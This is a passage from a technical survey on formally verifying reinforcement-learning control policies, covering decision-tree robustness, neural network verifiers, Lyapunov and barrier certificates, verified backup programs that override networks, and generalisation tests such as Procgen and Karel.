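Suppose the specification is that the robot must never accelerate within 4 metres of the wall. The first test alone proves this for every speed. But if the robot starts from rest 9 metres away, it accelerates three times and is then 3 metres from the wall with a speed of 3. It brakes twice, covering 2 metres and then 1 metre, and hits the wall.

From 10, 11 or 12 metres, the robot stops in time. From 13 metres it crashes again, because it slows down too early, speeds up and is then too close to stop. Every decision in both crashes obeys the one-step rule, which ignores speed. Similarly, years of checks on single decisions by the collision avoidance system ACAS Xu didn't rule out the collisions that Bak and Tran later found.

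### The smallest change that flips a tree's action

Sensors are never exact, so a common one-step question is how wrong the readings can be before the policy changes its action. Bastani and colleagues define a policy's robustness at a state as the largest ε for which changing every feature by up to ε leaves the action the same. Each leaf of a decision tree covers a box of states, so the robustness of a tree policy is the distance to the nearest leaf with a different action. This distance is the largest change that any single feature needs to reach the leaf.

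At 7 metres and a speed of 2, the robot accelerates. It would reach one braking leaf if the distance fell to 4, a change of 3, and the other if the speed rose just above 2.5, a change of 0.5. The robustness is the smaller of these changes, 0.5.

At 3 metres and a speed of 3.2, the robot brakes. To reach the only accelerating leaf, the distance reading must rise by 1 and the speed reading must fall by 0.7. Both errors can occur together, so the robustness is the larger of the two, 1. The other braking leaf is irrelevant because reaching it would not change the action.

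This number describes one state rather than the whole policy, and it is close to zero near any threshold where the action changes. It also gives equal weight to an error of half a metre and an error of half a metre per step, though one may be far more likely than the other. It does not show that the action is right, since a tree that always accelerates is perfectly robust even where accelerating is wrong.

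In 2018, Bastani and colleagues computed the robustness of their 769-node tree for Atari Pong at five random states. Each computation took just under 2.9 seconds, and the robustness values ranged from 0.5 to 2.8. DAGGER's tree of 7,967 nodes took 36 to 40 seconds per state. They also analysed a neural network at the same five states with Reluplex, then a leading SMT solver for networks. Four states took 12, 136, 641 and 649 seconds, and the fifth was unfinished after an hour. Reluplex computed robustness to within 0.1, compared with 0.00001 for the trees. They had trained the network separately, so the experiment didn't compare two forms of the same policy. Verifiers for networks have also improved a great deal since then.

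### How verifiers check a neural network

Suppose a network receives a robot's sideways offset x, which lies between −1 and 1, and computes a turning speed y with two hidden units:

y = max(0, x) + max(0, −x)

The specification is that y never exceeds 1.5. It holds because y is the size of x, which never exceeds 1, but a verifier has to prove this from the weights.

An exact solver searches for a counterexample, here an x in the allowed range that makes y greater than 1.5. Each hidden unit is either on or off, and the network is linear once the solver has fixed which units are on. With only the first unit on, y = x, so a counterexample would need x > 1.5. With only the second on, it would need x < −1.5. Both are out of range. The remaining combinations are possible only at x = 0, where y is 0. The solver has covered every case without finding a counterexample, so the specification holds.

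This method is sound, meaning it never classifies an unsafe policy as safe, and complete, meaning it always reaches an answer given enough time. But the problem is NP-hard, so verifying large networks can take far too long.

The alternative is to propagate bounds through the network. Each hidden unit in the example lies between 0 and 1, so y lies between 0 and 2. This range contains every output the network can produce, but also some it can't, because the calculation ignores the fact that the two units are never large together. A verifier can draw three conclusions from such an over-approximation:

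- If the range misses the unsafe set entirely, the policy is safe for all these inputs.
- If the range lies entirely inside the unsafe set, the policy is unsafe for all of them.
- If the two overlap only in part, nothing follows.

Here the range from 0 to 2 overlaps the unsafe values above 1.5, so the check is inconclusive even though the network is safe.

One remedy is to split the inputs. For x between −1 and 0, the first unit is always 0, so y lies between 0 and 1. The same bounds on y hold for x between 0 and 1, and the two results together prove the specification. Verifiers repeat such splits until every piece is settled or time runs out. In the worst case, the number of pieces grows exponentially.

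Another remedy is to bound each term with a straight line instead of a fixed number. On this range, max(0, x) is at most (1 + x)/2 and max(0, −x) is at most (1 − x)/2. When the verifier adds the two bounds, x cancels out and y is at most 1, which proves the specification without any splitting.

### What current verifiers can handle

The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, combines both remedies. It propagates linear bounds on a graphics processor, tightens them by using gradients to adjust their slopes, and splits the problem where the bounds remain too loose. For smaller networks it can also use a MILP solver. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that α,β-CROWN came first among seven tools. Each tool earned 10 points for every property it correctly proved or refuted and lost 150 for every wrong answer,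 which discouraged guessing. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues) reports that α,β-CROWN has won every year since 2021.

The competition's networks ranged from test cases with about 100 parameters to an image classifier with 138 million. The ACAS Xu networks have 13,000 each. Size is a poor guide to how hard a property is to verify, since some properties for the largest network allow only one pixel to change. The vision transformers had only two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters, but their attention layers are harder to bound, and their input pixels could change by no more than 1/255 of the full range.

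Many control policies are small enough for these tools. Marzari and colleagues compared verifiers on policies for tasks such as cart-pole and Lunar Lander. Each check covered a single decision and tested whether sensor noise could change the action. Exact solvers scaled worse than bound propagation as the number of properties grew, and α,β-CROWN was among the tools that scaled best.

Some tools return the set of states in which the policy chooses a forbidden action, instead of a yes or no answer. Designers can then collect more training data in those states or block the policy there. For an aircraft collision avoidance network, an exact method took 6,352 seconds to map this set. PREMAP found 90.8% of it in 12.8 seconds without error, and RF-ProVe, a sampling method, found 90.5% in 0.3 seconds with an error of 0.06%.

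Policies with memory remain difficult to verify because their actions depend on an internal state built up from everything the agent has observed. A verifier that can't rule out internal states that never occur may report a counterexample that no sequence of observations could produce.

### Proving that a Pong player never loses

Bastani and colleagues' proof about the 31-node Pong tree covers an unlimited number of steps. In their simplified game, a wall at the top of the court replaces the opponent. The court is 30 wide and 20 high, and the ball's vertical speed is between 1 and 2. The player loses if the ball reaches the bottom without hitting the paddle, which is 8 wide.

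A solver can't follow an endless game step by step, so the researchers looked for an invariant, a condition that will hold again each time it holds. Theirs is that a ball in the upper half of the court will be there again within 40 steps. A missed ball ends the game, so a ball that returns can't have been missed. The same claim then applies again, and so on for ever. Forty steps are enough for the slowest ball to travel the full height of the court and back, but without a minimum ball speed no fixed number of steps would be enough.

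The claim becomes a single formula:

(start in upper half) ∧ (step 1 follows the rules) ∧ … ∧ (step 40 follows the rules) ⇒ (in upper half after step 1 ∨ … ∨ after step 40)

The symbols ∧, ∨ and ⇒ stand for "and", "or" and "implies". A step follows the rules if the tree's action and the physics turn the old state into the new one. The ball moves in straight lines between bounces, and the tree takes a fixed action within each box of states, so all the conditions are linear and suit an SMT solver.

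The researchers gave the negation of this formula to the solver Z3, which searched for a starting state in the upper half followed by 40 legal steps that never return there. Any solution is a counterexample. If none exists, the claim holds for the whole continuous range of starting states.

Z3 first found the counterexample described earlier, near the edge of the screen. The researchers found that they could either add a test to the tree or leave the policy unchanged and widen the paddle from 8 to 9. Z3 proved that either repair is enough, but widening the paddle is only an option if the designer is free to change the equipment.

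The original neural network didn't fail in this situation, so the flaw arose when the tree copied it. The researchers couldn't tell whether the network had other flaws. A proof about a tree doesn't apply to the network it copies, or vice versa.

### Cart-pole and other systems with curved dynamics

Bastani and colleagues had no such invariant for cart-pole, so their proof covers only ten steps. The true dynamics involve sines and cosines, which they replaced with a linear approximation that is accurate only while the pole is nearly upright. Z3 completed the proof in 1.5 seconds for starting states with all four variables within 0.05 of zero.

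Newer tools can work with the nonlinear equations. They compute a set that contains every state the system could be in after one time step, then use that set to compute the one for the next step. Each set over-approximates the reachable states, and the excess can build up over time.

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2026 competition in which four such tools took part. One of them, CORA, proved that a neural controller keeps a cart and pole within 0.001 of the target from 8 to 10 seconds after the start. The controller makes one decision every 0.02 seconds, so the proof covers 500 decisions instead of ten. However, CORA could prove this only after the researchers had cut the starting range of each of the four variables to 40% of its original width, which leaves less than 3% of the original starting region.

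A spacecraft docking controller trained by reinforcement learning was even harder to verify. Its simulated runs looked stable, but CORA's reachable sets grew so large over the 40-second manoeuvre that CORA could neither prove nor refute that the spacecraft stayed within the speed limit.

Training can make a controller easier to verify. In a navigation task, CORA needed 412 seconds and repeated splitting to verify a controller trained by ordinary reinforcement learning. It verified a second network of the same size, trained on small sets of states instead of single states, in 2.3 seconds.

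Some specifications also depend on what the agent has already done. To check that Manganaris and colleagues' office robot keeps returning to both offices, a verifier needs a small state machine that records which office comes next. The verifier must then examine combinations of environment and machine states. Marzari and colleagues warn that the combined model can be exponentially larger than the original.

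### Predicate abstraction and tree ensembles

Planning problems often have far too many states to examine one at a time. Policy predicate abstraction groups them using predicates, which are conditions such as "the distance is at most 4". All states that give the same answers to every predicate form one abstract state. The method then works as follows:

1. For each pair of abstract states, ask a solver whether the policy can move from some state in the first group to some state in the second. If so, connect the two.
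2. Look for a path from a starting group to a group that contains an unsafe state. If there is none, the policy is safe.
3. If there is a path, check whether a real run can follow it. If so, the policy is unsafe.
4. Otherwise, add predicates that rule out the false path and start again.

Suppose the robot starts 10 metres from the wall and the only predicate is "the distance is at most 4". The abstraction has two groups, near and far. The robot can move from far to near, and the near group contains the crash, so the abstraction has a path to a crash. The real robot stops 1 metre short of the wall, so this path doesn't correspond to a real crash. Another predicate that compares distance with speed could separate the near states that end in a crash from those that don't.

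Only step 1 depends on the form of the policy. Jain, Cascioli and colleagues therefore applied the method to tree ensembles, which score each action by adding up the outputs of several trees, in *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction*. They trained the ensembles to imitate neural networks and used Veritas, a solver built for tree ensembles. Veritas was at least ten times as fast as general-purpose solvers on all but the smallest problems.

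The ensembles usually performed about as well as their neural teachers, though good ones were sometimes hard to learn on Beluga, a logistics problem based on an Airbus application. The researchers could often verify the ensembles orders of magnitude faster. In several cases they proved an ensemble safe, sometimes within seconds, while the analysis of its teacher hit the 12-hour limit. A standard model checker was also competitive on many of the tree policies, so the speed doesn't come only from predicate abstraction. On the neural policies, the model checker succeeded only in finding unsafe runs in one type of problem.

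Jain and colleagues also studied a wheeled robot that can turn left, turn right or move forward. Earlier researchers had checked only whether it ever moves forward when directly in front of an obstacle. Jain and colleagues checked whether it could hit an obstacle that starts K steps away. For a safe neural policy, the verification time didn't grow with K, because the method kept finding the same small reason for safety. The robot's lack of momentum may explain this. If it never moves forward when directly in front of an obstacle, it can't hit one that starts further away, so the one-step property is enough here.

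### Networks built from logical formulas

Formula neural networks keep the layers of a neural network but replace its hidden units with logical formulas. In *Formula Neural Networks as Action Policies in Safety-Critical Planning* (2026), Putrich, Bauerschmidt and colleagues trained them to imitate neural policies on 26 planning problems. The inputs are true-or-false conditions, such as "x = 3" or "y ≤ 5". Each formula joins some of these with "and" or "or", and an action's score is the sum of the weights of the true formulas. Each network has 128 to 512 formulas, so the policies are still long to read, but an SMT solver can handle them directly.

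The researchers trained some networks to predict the teacher's action and others to predict the teacher's score for every action. They then applied predicate abstraction to each policy, with a 24-hour limit. The table shows the results for networks whose input conditions came from the planning model.

| Policy | Runs that reach the goal | Runs that fail | Proved safe | Proved unsafe | Timed out |
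|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural teacher | 83% | 6% | 4 | 1 | 21 |
| Formula network, trained on actions | 82% | 5% | 1 | 11 | 14 |
| Formula network, trained on scores | 57% | 12% | 4 | 12 | 10 |

Verification timed out less often on the formula networks than on the teachers, but it proved no more of them safe. Most of the additional results were proofs that a policy was unsafe, which testing can often show with less effort. For 18 of the 21 teachers on which verification timed out, Putrich and colleagues found unsafe runs just by sampling. The comparison is also somewhat biased towards the formula networks, because the researchers trained several for each problem and kept the one with the best verification result.

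The speedup is clearer where a proof of safety succeeded. In one case, verification took 22,528 seconds for the teacher and 43 seconds for the formula network. In a transport problem, a formula network was provably safe although its teacher wasn't.

Training on scores led to more safe policies, probably because the scores show how bad an unsafe action is, while a record of chosen actions doesn't. But networks trained this way reached the goal much less often. A policy that loops forever counts as safe here as long as it never enters a failure state.

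When the input conditions had one input for every possible value of every variable, the formulas became five to ten times as long, and there were 5 more timeouts for networks trained on actions and 11 more for those trained on scores.

### The model behind the proof

Every many-step proof depends on how the environment is modelled. Sasaki and colleagues' benchmarks include VerticalCAS, a set of networks that tell a pilot when to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. The specification requires the two aircraft to stay more than 100 feet apart vertically over the next ten seconds. With the aircraft initially descending at 22.5 feet per second, CORA proved this for a pilot who always responds with the middle of the permitted accelerations. With the same networks and starting conditions, it found a violation for a pilot who always picks the permitted acceleration that brings the aircraft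 closest together.

Designers can guard against such errors by building a model that allows more behaviours than the real system. Jain and colleagues did this for their wheeled robot, whose sensor readings change nonlinearly as it moves. Their model allows a range of possible readings after each action. If the policy is safe for all of them, it is also safe for the real readings, provided that these fall within the range. However, an unsafe run in the model may be impossible in reality.

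One-step proofs need no model of the environment, but they still depend on the features that describe the state. Bastani and colleagues' decision tree for Atari Pong receives positions and velocities that a separate program extracts from the screen. If that program misplaces the ball by more than the tree's robustness at that state, the guarantee no longer applies.

Some researchers verify an image-based policy together with a second network that generates its images. In one benchmark from Kaulen and colleagues' competition, the policy steers an aircraft along a taxiway using camera images. The second network generates these images from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. The verifier analyses both networks as one, so it can start from these few inputs instead of thousands of pixels. Any guarantee covers only the images that the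 second network can generate, which may not include everything a real camera would see.

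## Certificates for safety and stability over unlimited time

A proof that follows a policy step by step covers only a finite number of steps. In *VESPA*, König, Marton and colleagues (2026) checked six tree policies for cart-pole, all with near-perfect returns, by computing boxes that contain every state the system could reach after each step. The verifier proved all six safe for the first ten steps, the length of Bastani and colleagues' proof, but couldn't prove any of them safe for 200. Two do fail later, one of them from only 12 of 100 million random starting states. Longer proofs also need more memory. When the researchers retrained trees to make them safer, the verifier ran out of memory before step 200 in 40 of 48 runs.

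A certificate is a function that assigns a number to every state, with conditions on how that number can change in a single step. If the conditions hold throughout a region that no run can leave, they hold at every later step, so there is no need to follow the runs themselves.

### Three kinds of certificate

Suppose x is a car's distance from the centre of its lane, negative on the left, and the policy halves it at each step. The next position is then x′ = 0.5x. To prove that the car approaches the centre from any position, we can use a Lyapunov function, a continuous function V with three properties:

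- V(0) = 0 at the target.
- V(x) > 0 everywhere else.
- V(x′) < V(x) at every state except the target.

V(x) = x² meets the first two conditions. It also meets the third, because V(x′) − V(x) = 0.25x² − x² = −0.75x², which is negative unless x is 0. From a distance of 8, the car moves to 4, 2 and 1, while V falls from 64 to 16, 4 and 1. The algebra covers every starting position and every future step, so no simulation is needed.

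A barrier function proves that the system never enters a bad region. Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019), in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, use these conditions:

- B(x) > 0 at every unsafe state.
- B(x) ≤ 0 at every starting state.
- B(x′) ≤ B(x) at every step.

If the car starts within 5 of the centre and is unsafe beyond 10, B(x) = x² − 50 is a valid barrier function. It is at most −25 at the start and above 50 in the unsafe region, and it never rises as the car moves. A barrier function doesn't prove stability. If each step took the car from x to −x, a car that started at 5 would alternate between 5 and −5 forever. B would still prove that the car is safe, although the car never settles.

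When chance affects the next state, a supermartingale can replace these functions. Its expected value at the next step is never higher than its current value, though it may rise in a particular run. Suppose the car's distance x halves with probability 0.9 and doubles with probability 0.1. The expected value of x² at the next step is 0.9 × 0.25x² + 0.1 × 4x² = 0.625x², so x² is a supermartingale.

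Because x² is also never negative, the probability that x² ever reaches some level is at most its starting value divided by that level. A car that starts at 1 therefore has at most a 1 in 100 chance of ever reaching a distance of 10. The true probability is 1 in 6,561, so a valid certificate can give a very loose bound. To prove that a system reaches a goal with probability one, researchers use a supermartingale whose expected value falls by at least a fixed amount at each step until the system reaches the goal.

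### Training a certificate and checking it

Engineers traditionally designed Lyapunov functions by hand, often from the energy of a physical system. Abate (2025), in *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, describes how to train a neural network as the certificate instead. A learner and a verifier take turns:

1. The learner trains the network on sampled states, with a penalty wherever it breaks one of the conditions.
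2. The verifier, often an SMT solver, uses the full model of the system to search for any state that breaks a condition.
3. If it finds one, the learner adds this state to its samples and trains again.
4. If it proves that there is none, the loop ends.

For the car that halves its distance, a learner with samples only at 1 and 2 might propose V(x) = x. This is positive and falls at both samples, but the verifier could return x = −1, where V is negative. After adding that state to its samples, the learner might switch to V(x) = x².

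When the loop ends successfully, the conditions hold at every state in the region, including states the learner never sampled, no matter how unreliable the training was. If the loop doesn't end, we learn little about the policy. The system may be unsafe or unstable, the network may be too small to represent a valid certificate, or the verifier's bounds may be too loose. A state that the verifier returns shows a fault in the certificate, but the policy may still behave well there.

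Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, trained a controller and a certificate together for two systems with two state variables each, a pendulum and a vehicle that follows a circular path. Training both networks from random weights often failed, so they first trained the controller to copy a standard one designed for a linear approximation of the system. During training, they used a fast gradient search to find states that violated the certificate's conditions, and they used a mixed-integer solver for the final proof.

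The certified region is smaller than the region where the solver checks the conditions. For the pendulum, the solver checked a square in which the angle and angular speed are each between -12 and 12, an area of 576. A run that starts near the edge could leave the square, and nothing is proved outside it. The certificate therefore covers only the states in the square where V is below a level c, chosen to be lower than any value of V just outside the square. V falls at every step, so a run that starts in this region cannot leave the square.

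They then checked larger squares without retraining the networks. The table gives the average certified area before and after this expansion for three of the six certificate types. A PLNet is a network whose output always lies between two quadratic functions, so it is positive everywhere except at the target.

| Certificate | Pendulum | Pendulum, expanded | Path following | Path following, expanded |
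|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic function | 60 | 324 | 12.1 | 55.8 |
| Plain network | 40 | 194 | 9.8 | 16.0 |
| PLNet | 132 | 821 | 13.6 | 24.2 |

Even the PLNet initially certified only 23% of the pendulum's square. On path following, the quadratic function, a much older certificate, covered more than twice the PLNet's area after expansion. Of the 60 runs across all six types, 59 succeeded within the 15-minute limit, with average total times from 73 to 359 seconds.

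The pendulum was an easy case because the controller can lift it directly from any angle. Its motor can produce about eight times the torque needed to hold it horizontal. The proofs also leave out a small area around the target, where V falls by too little for the solver to check reliably. They can therefore show that the system gets close to the target, but not that it converges to it.

### Stability of a three-node cart-pole tree

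The cart-pole tree that earned the maximum reward but was unstable imitated a neural network that was also unstable. Bastani and colleagues therefore trained another tree to imitate a planner that repeatedly approximates the physics as linear and is stable near the upright position. The new tree has one test and two leaves, and each leaf has a linear formula for the force on the cart.

The researchers looked for a Lyapunov function using sum-of-squares optimisation. A polynomial that equals a sum of squares can't be negative. For example, x² + 2xy + 2y² equals (x + y)² + y², so it is never below zero. The optimiser searches for a function V and for sums of squares that prove that V meets the Lyapunov conditions. This requires polynomial dynamics, so they replaced the sines and cosines in the equations with polynomials of degree five.

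The optimisation took 3.9 seconds and certified a region that includes every state in which all four variables are within 0.03 of zero (1.7 degrees for the pole's angle). These states form a box with 13% of the volume of the starting region in the ten-step safety proof. Another method, which checks small cells one by one, ran for more than ten minutes and certified a region 10¹⁵ times smaller.

The Lyapunov function V applies to the formula in the leaf that contains the upright position. Bastani and colleagues take the part of its stable region that lies inside this leaf. However, a run that starts there could leave the leaf on the way to the target, and the other formula would then take over. The argument is complete only for a set of states where V is below some level and which lies entirely within the leaf.

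### A verified program behind a neural policy

Zhu and colleagues avoid verifying the neural network. They instead find a simple program that is provably safe and use it to override the network when necessary. For a pendulum with angle η and angular speed ω, one such program is:

action = −12.05η − 5.87ω

If the pendulum leans right and is falling to the right, the program pushes it left.

The method finds a program by making small random changes to the constants and repeatedly moving them in directions that bring the program's actions closer to the network's, with a large penalty for unsafe states. It then uses sum-of-squares optimisation to look for a polynomial barrier function. If it can't find one, it picks a starting state and repeatedly halves the range of starting states around it until a proof succeeds, then moves on to a starting state that no proof covers yet. The final policy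 joins the programs with if-statements that use the barrier functions to decide which program applies. The ranges can keep shrinking forever, so the method may never finish.

While the system runs, the method predicts the state that the network's action would lead to. If the barrier function is at most zero at that state, the system takes the network's action. Otherwise it takes the program's action, which the proof ensures will keep it in the certified region. The combination is therefore safe whatever action the network proposes, as long as the model is correct.

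Zhu and colleagues tested 15 systems with 1,000 runs of 5,000 steps each. The networks alone had failures on eight of them, and the programs prevented all of these. Four examples are:

| System | State variables | Failures of the network alone | Overrides by the program | Time to find the program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 60 | 65 | 1,107 s |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 47 | 1,799 | 998 s |
| Convoy of eight cars | 16 | 40 | 1,080 | 1,217 s |
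| Oscillator with filter | 18 | 371 | 93,703 | 618 s |

Overrides were rare even for the oscillator, at about 2% of decisions, though roughly a quarter of them were unnecessary. Keeping the network also improved performance. In cart-pole, the network and program together took 681 steps on average to settle, compared with 1,913 for the program alone.

The method can also add a new safety limit without retraining the network. Zhu and colleagues took a pendulum network trained with a limit of 90 degrees and tightened it to 30 degrees. The network broke the new limit 41 times in 1,000 runs. A new program prevented every violation and overrode only 414 of the network's five million decisions.

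These proofs rely on approximate models. Where the equations aren't polynomial, Zhu and colleagues replace them with polynomial approximations, and they treat motion as a series of short straight steps. The proofs can allow for bounded disturbances, but the guarantee holds only if the bounds also cover the model's errors.

### Staying safe while learning

A program found after training can't prevent accidents during training. Anderson, Verma and colleagues (2020), in *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration*, address this with REVEL, which builds on PROPEL's cycle of adding a neural component and imitating the result. REVEL starts with a hand-written policy g and a set of states φ that g provably never leaves. The agent follows a neural network f under one condition:

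use f(s) if every possible next state lies in φ; otherwise use g(s)

Each round has three steps:

1. Train a network to copy g.
2. Improve the network by reinforcement learning while g and φ stay fixed, so that every action during training remains safe.
3. Find a new g that imitates the combined policy, and prove it safe together with a new φ.

The policy g uses a different linear formula in each part of the state space, which makes it much easier to verify than a neural network. Anderson and colleagues report that leading verifiers couldn't verify any of the networks from their experiments within half an hour.

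Updating g matters because g can stop the agent from learning if it is too cautious. When g acts, the network gets no useful feedback on its own choice. REVEL's performance bound therefore has the same terms as PROPEL's, plus one that grows with the probability that g takes over.

On ten control tasks, Anderson and colleagues compared REVEL with two standard algorithms, DDPG with a penalty for unsafe states and CPO, which is designed to limit safety costs. Both standard algorithms broke the safety rules on eight tasks. In a cruise control task, where a car must follow another without hitting it, DDPG averaged 4 violations per run and CPO averaged 673. REVEL's cost was similar to DDPG's or better on seven of the ten tasks. On four tasks, REVEL also beat a version of itself that never updates g, by a wide margin on two of them.

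Verification took most of REVEL's training time. On eight of the tasks, finding new safe policies used 87% of the training time on average. For one task this took about seven hours, compared with 16 minutes for training the network. REVEL also requires a handwritten worst-case model of each environment. Its theory allows proofs for unlimited time, but the safety properties in the experiments covered only a limited time.

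To reduce these demands, König and colleagues later fine-tuned the policy itself, so no second policy is needed when it runs. They trace each violation back to earlier states and start half of the new training episodes there. In 53 of 60 runs on a continuous version of Mountain Car, this produced a tree that provably reaches the goal within 200 steps from every starting position. Retraining from ordinary starting states succeeded in 46 runs, so the extra states helped, but most of the success came from repeated training and checking. A guarantee over 200 steps is enough for this task because the car only has to reach the goal once.

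In cart-pole, which has to stay safe throughout, the average proof grew from 64 steps to at least 93, while the average return fell from 496 to 423. *RECREG* (2026) instead learns a backup policy and estimates where that policy is likely to be safe, so its guarantee is probabilistic.

### Small systems with known physics

Certificates are hardest to find and check when there are many state variables. If a verifier divides each variable's range into ten parts, two variables give 100 cells and 18 give 10¹⁸. Polynomial certificates also take longer to find as their degree rises. For the convoy of eight cars, Zhu and colleagues needed 173 seconds to find a barrier function of degree two and 540 seconds for degree four, and they found none of degree eight within two hours. Degree two was too simple for the pendulum, so a lower degree isn't always an option. Their 18-variable system is less complex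 than it sounds, because 16 of its variables belong to a filter that smooths the signal.

*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) argues that SMT and mixed-integer solvers scale poorly partly because they make little use of graphics processors. α,β-CROWN can bound a certificate's conditions on tens of thousands of cells at once. But faster checks have not yet led to certificates for much larger systems. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) reports checks that take about two seconds or less, but its examples are a pendulum, path following and a system with three state variables. Marzari and colleagues conclude that learned certificates shift the burden of verification rather than remove it, because someone still has to verify the certificate.

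A policy may work outside its certified region, even when that region is small. In *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026), a solver certified a controller that holds an iron ball at a set height. The Lyapunov function also decreased well outside the certified region, which suggests that the controller works for more starting states than the proof covers.

To depend less on a known model, recent work that Abate cites drops the solver and uses the training samples to give a statistical guarantee about the certificate. This guarantee has a small chance of being wrong.

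## Tests of generalisation to new situations

A certificate covers only the situations its model describes, and most policies have no certificate. Researchers therefore usually measure generalisation by training a policy in one set of situations and testing it in another.

The generalisation gap is the average return in the training situations minus the average return in the new ones. A small gap isn't always good, since a policy with zero return in every situation has a gap of zero. The gap can also be large because the new situations are harder, even if the policy handles them well. Suppose the factory machine used in training wears out with probability 0.5 at each run, but a new machine wears out with probability 0.9. The sensible policy's return falls from 16 to 13.8, although no other policy would do better on the new machine.

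The result also depends on how the new situations differ from those in training. New video game levels resemble the training levels if the same random generator produced both. A maze ten times as wide as any in training is a harder test because it lies outside the training range. A policy that handles new levels from the same generator may still fail in the larger maze.

### Procgen and the score of random play

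Procgen, which Cobbe and colleagues released in 2020, became the standard test of generalisation to new instances. It has 16 games, each with a generator that varies the layout, appearance and objects of its levels. Agents usually train on 200 levels of a game and then play levels they have never seen.

Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, argues that the gap between an agent's scores on training levels and new levels means little without the score of an agent that acts at random on the same levels. In the game Heist, for example, an agent gets a reward of 10 for completing a level and nothing otherwise. After 25 million steps of training, agents averaged 6.94 on their 200 training levels and 3.00 on new ones, where random play scored 3.15. What the agents had learned about the training levels did not measurably help them on new ones. After 8 million steps,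 with some different settings, the averages were 4.42 and 2.88, so the longer run had a larger gap but almost the same score on new levels.

The generalisation gap also depends on how the agent picks its actions. Many policies give a probability for each action, and a tester can either sample from these probabilities or always take the most probable action. In the game Miner, the same trained networks scored 5.93 on new levels with sampling and 0.60 when they always took the most probable action, while random play scored 1.17. Keshari suggests that an agent that always takes the most probable action can repeat a failing move forever, whereas random play would eventually get unstuck. The gap was 1.55 with sampling and 0.61 without it, so someone comparing only the gaps would have chosen the worse policy.

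Few researchers seem to have chosen between these methods deliberately. Keshari checked the published code of twelve Procgen projects, eleven of which test agents on new levels. All eleven draw actions from the probabilities when they test this kind of policy, but nine don't state this choice explicitly in the code that runs the test. The agents in Keshari's experiments had little training, and the two methods should differ less for agents that more strongly favour one action.

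Researchers were still using the 200-level test in 2026. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026), for example, reports on agents that trained on the first 200 levels of each game and then played an unlimited stream of later ones. Other benchmarks now change a game's rules or appearance instead of its levels, which can reveal failures that new levels don't.

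### The original evidence for programs

The claim that programs generalise better than neural networks rests mostly on tests in situations outside the training range. Verma and colleagues trained the programs from their NDPS search on one racing track and ran them on four others. The programs finished all four, while the neural networks crashed on every one after 1.6 to 3.2 kilometres.

The programs also steered more smoothly and coped better with faulty sensors. When the researchers randomly blocked the readings for engine speed and track position half the time, the program for the easier training track drove 1,976 metres before crashing, compared with 21 metres for the network. Verma and colleagues suggested that a well-designed language stops a program from fitting one track too closely.

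Trivedi and colleagues trained policies for the grid robot Karel on grids 8 or 12 squares wide and tested them on grids 100 squares wide. The programs that LEAPS found still climbed the stairs and escaped the maze every time, while the networks almost always failed. Inala and colleagues trained their state machines to leave parking spaces with 12 to 13.5 units between the two parked cars, then tested them with 11 to 12 units.

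### What happened when the networks trained differently

Rajabpour and colleagues repeated these comparisons with simple changes to the networks' training. For the racing task, they suspected that the networks had learned to drive too fast for tracks with sharper bends. The reward at each step was:

βV cos θ − |V sin θ| − V|d|

V is the car's speed, θ is the angle between the car and the track, and d is the car's distance from the centre line. The original reward had β = 1. Rajabpour and colleagues lowered it to 0.5, which halves the reward for progress but leaves the penalties unchanged. When the car is on the centre line, driving faster increases the original reward as long as the car points within 45 degrees of the track's direction. Under the cautious reward, the limit is about 27 degrees, so the car has more reason to slow down in a bend.

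The table gives lap times in seconds. The brackets show how many of the networks that had learned the training track also finished the unseen one.

| Track | NDPS program | Network, original reward | Network, cautious reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track-1 (training) | 62 | 54 | 77 |
| G-Track-2 | 101 | crashed | 108 (10 of 13) |
| E-Road | 112 | crashed | 114 (9 of 13) |
| Aalborg (training) | 159 | 110 | 144 |
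| Alpine-2 | 197 | crashed | 193 (4 of 4) |
| Ruudskogen | 200 | crashed | 166 (4 of 4) |

These success rates leave out most of the networks. Only 13 of 30 learned to complete G-Track-1, and only 4 of 15 learned Aalborg. If we count every network, between 27% and 33% finished each unseen track. The experiment therefore shows that a network can generalise to new tracks, but not that training reliably produces one that does. The results for the programs and the original networks come from only three training runs each.

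Slow driving doesn't fully explain the program's generalisation either. On G-Track-1, the program was only 8 seconds slower than the network that crashed elsewhere and 15 seconds faster than the cautious networks, yet it finished both related tracks. Rajabpour and colleagues conjecture that programs would lose their advantage if the search could optimise them better for the training track, but they didn't test this.

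The Karel results changed more. Trivedi and colleagues used two networks. One took the whole grid as input and had never been trained on anything like a grid 100 squares wide. The other took only the robot's local perceptions and had a built-in memory that made it harder to train. Rajabpour and colleagues gave a small network without memory these local perceptions and its own last action. It needs the last action because the robot can perceive the same surroundings on its way up the stairs as on its way down.

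The next table shows average returns on the large grids, where 1 is the maximum.

| Task | LEAPS program | Network, whole grid | Network with memory | Small network, last action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climb stairs | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Maze | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 1.00 |
| Top up markers | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 1.00 |
| Visit four corners | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| Harvest every square | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

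The small network solved four of the five tasks perfectly in all 30 training runs and beat the programs on two of them. On the harvesting task, it scored 0.59 on small grids but failed on large ones, as every other policy did. In three of the tasks, its training covered every possible placement of the robot and the goal, which may also have helped.

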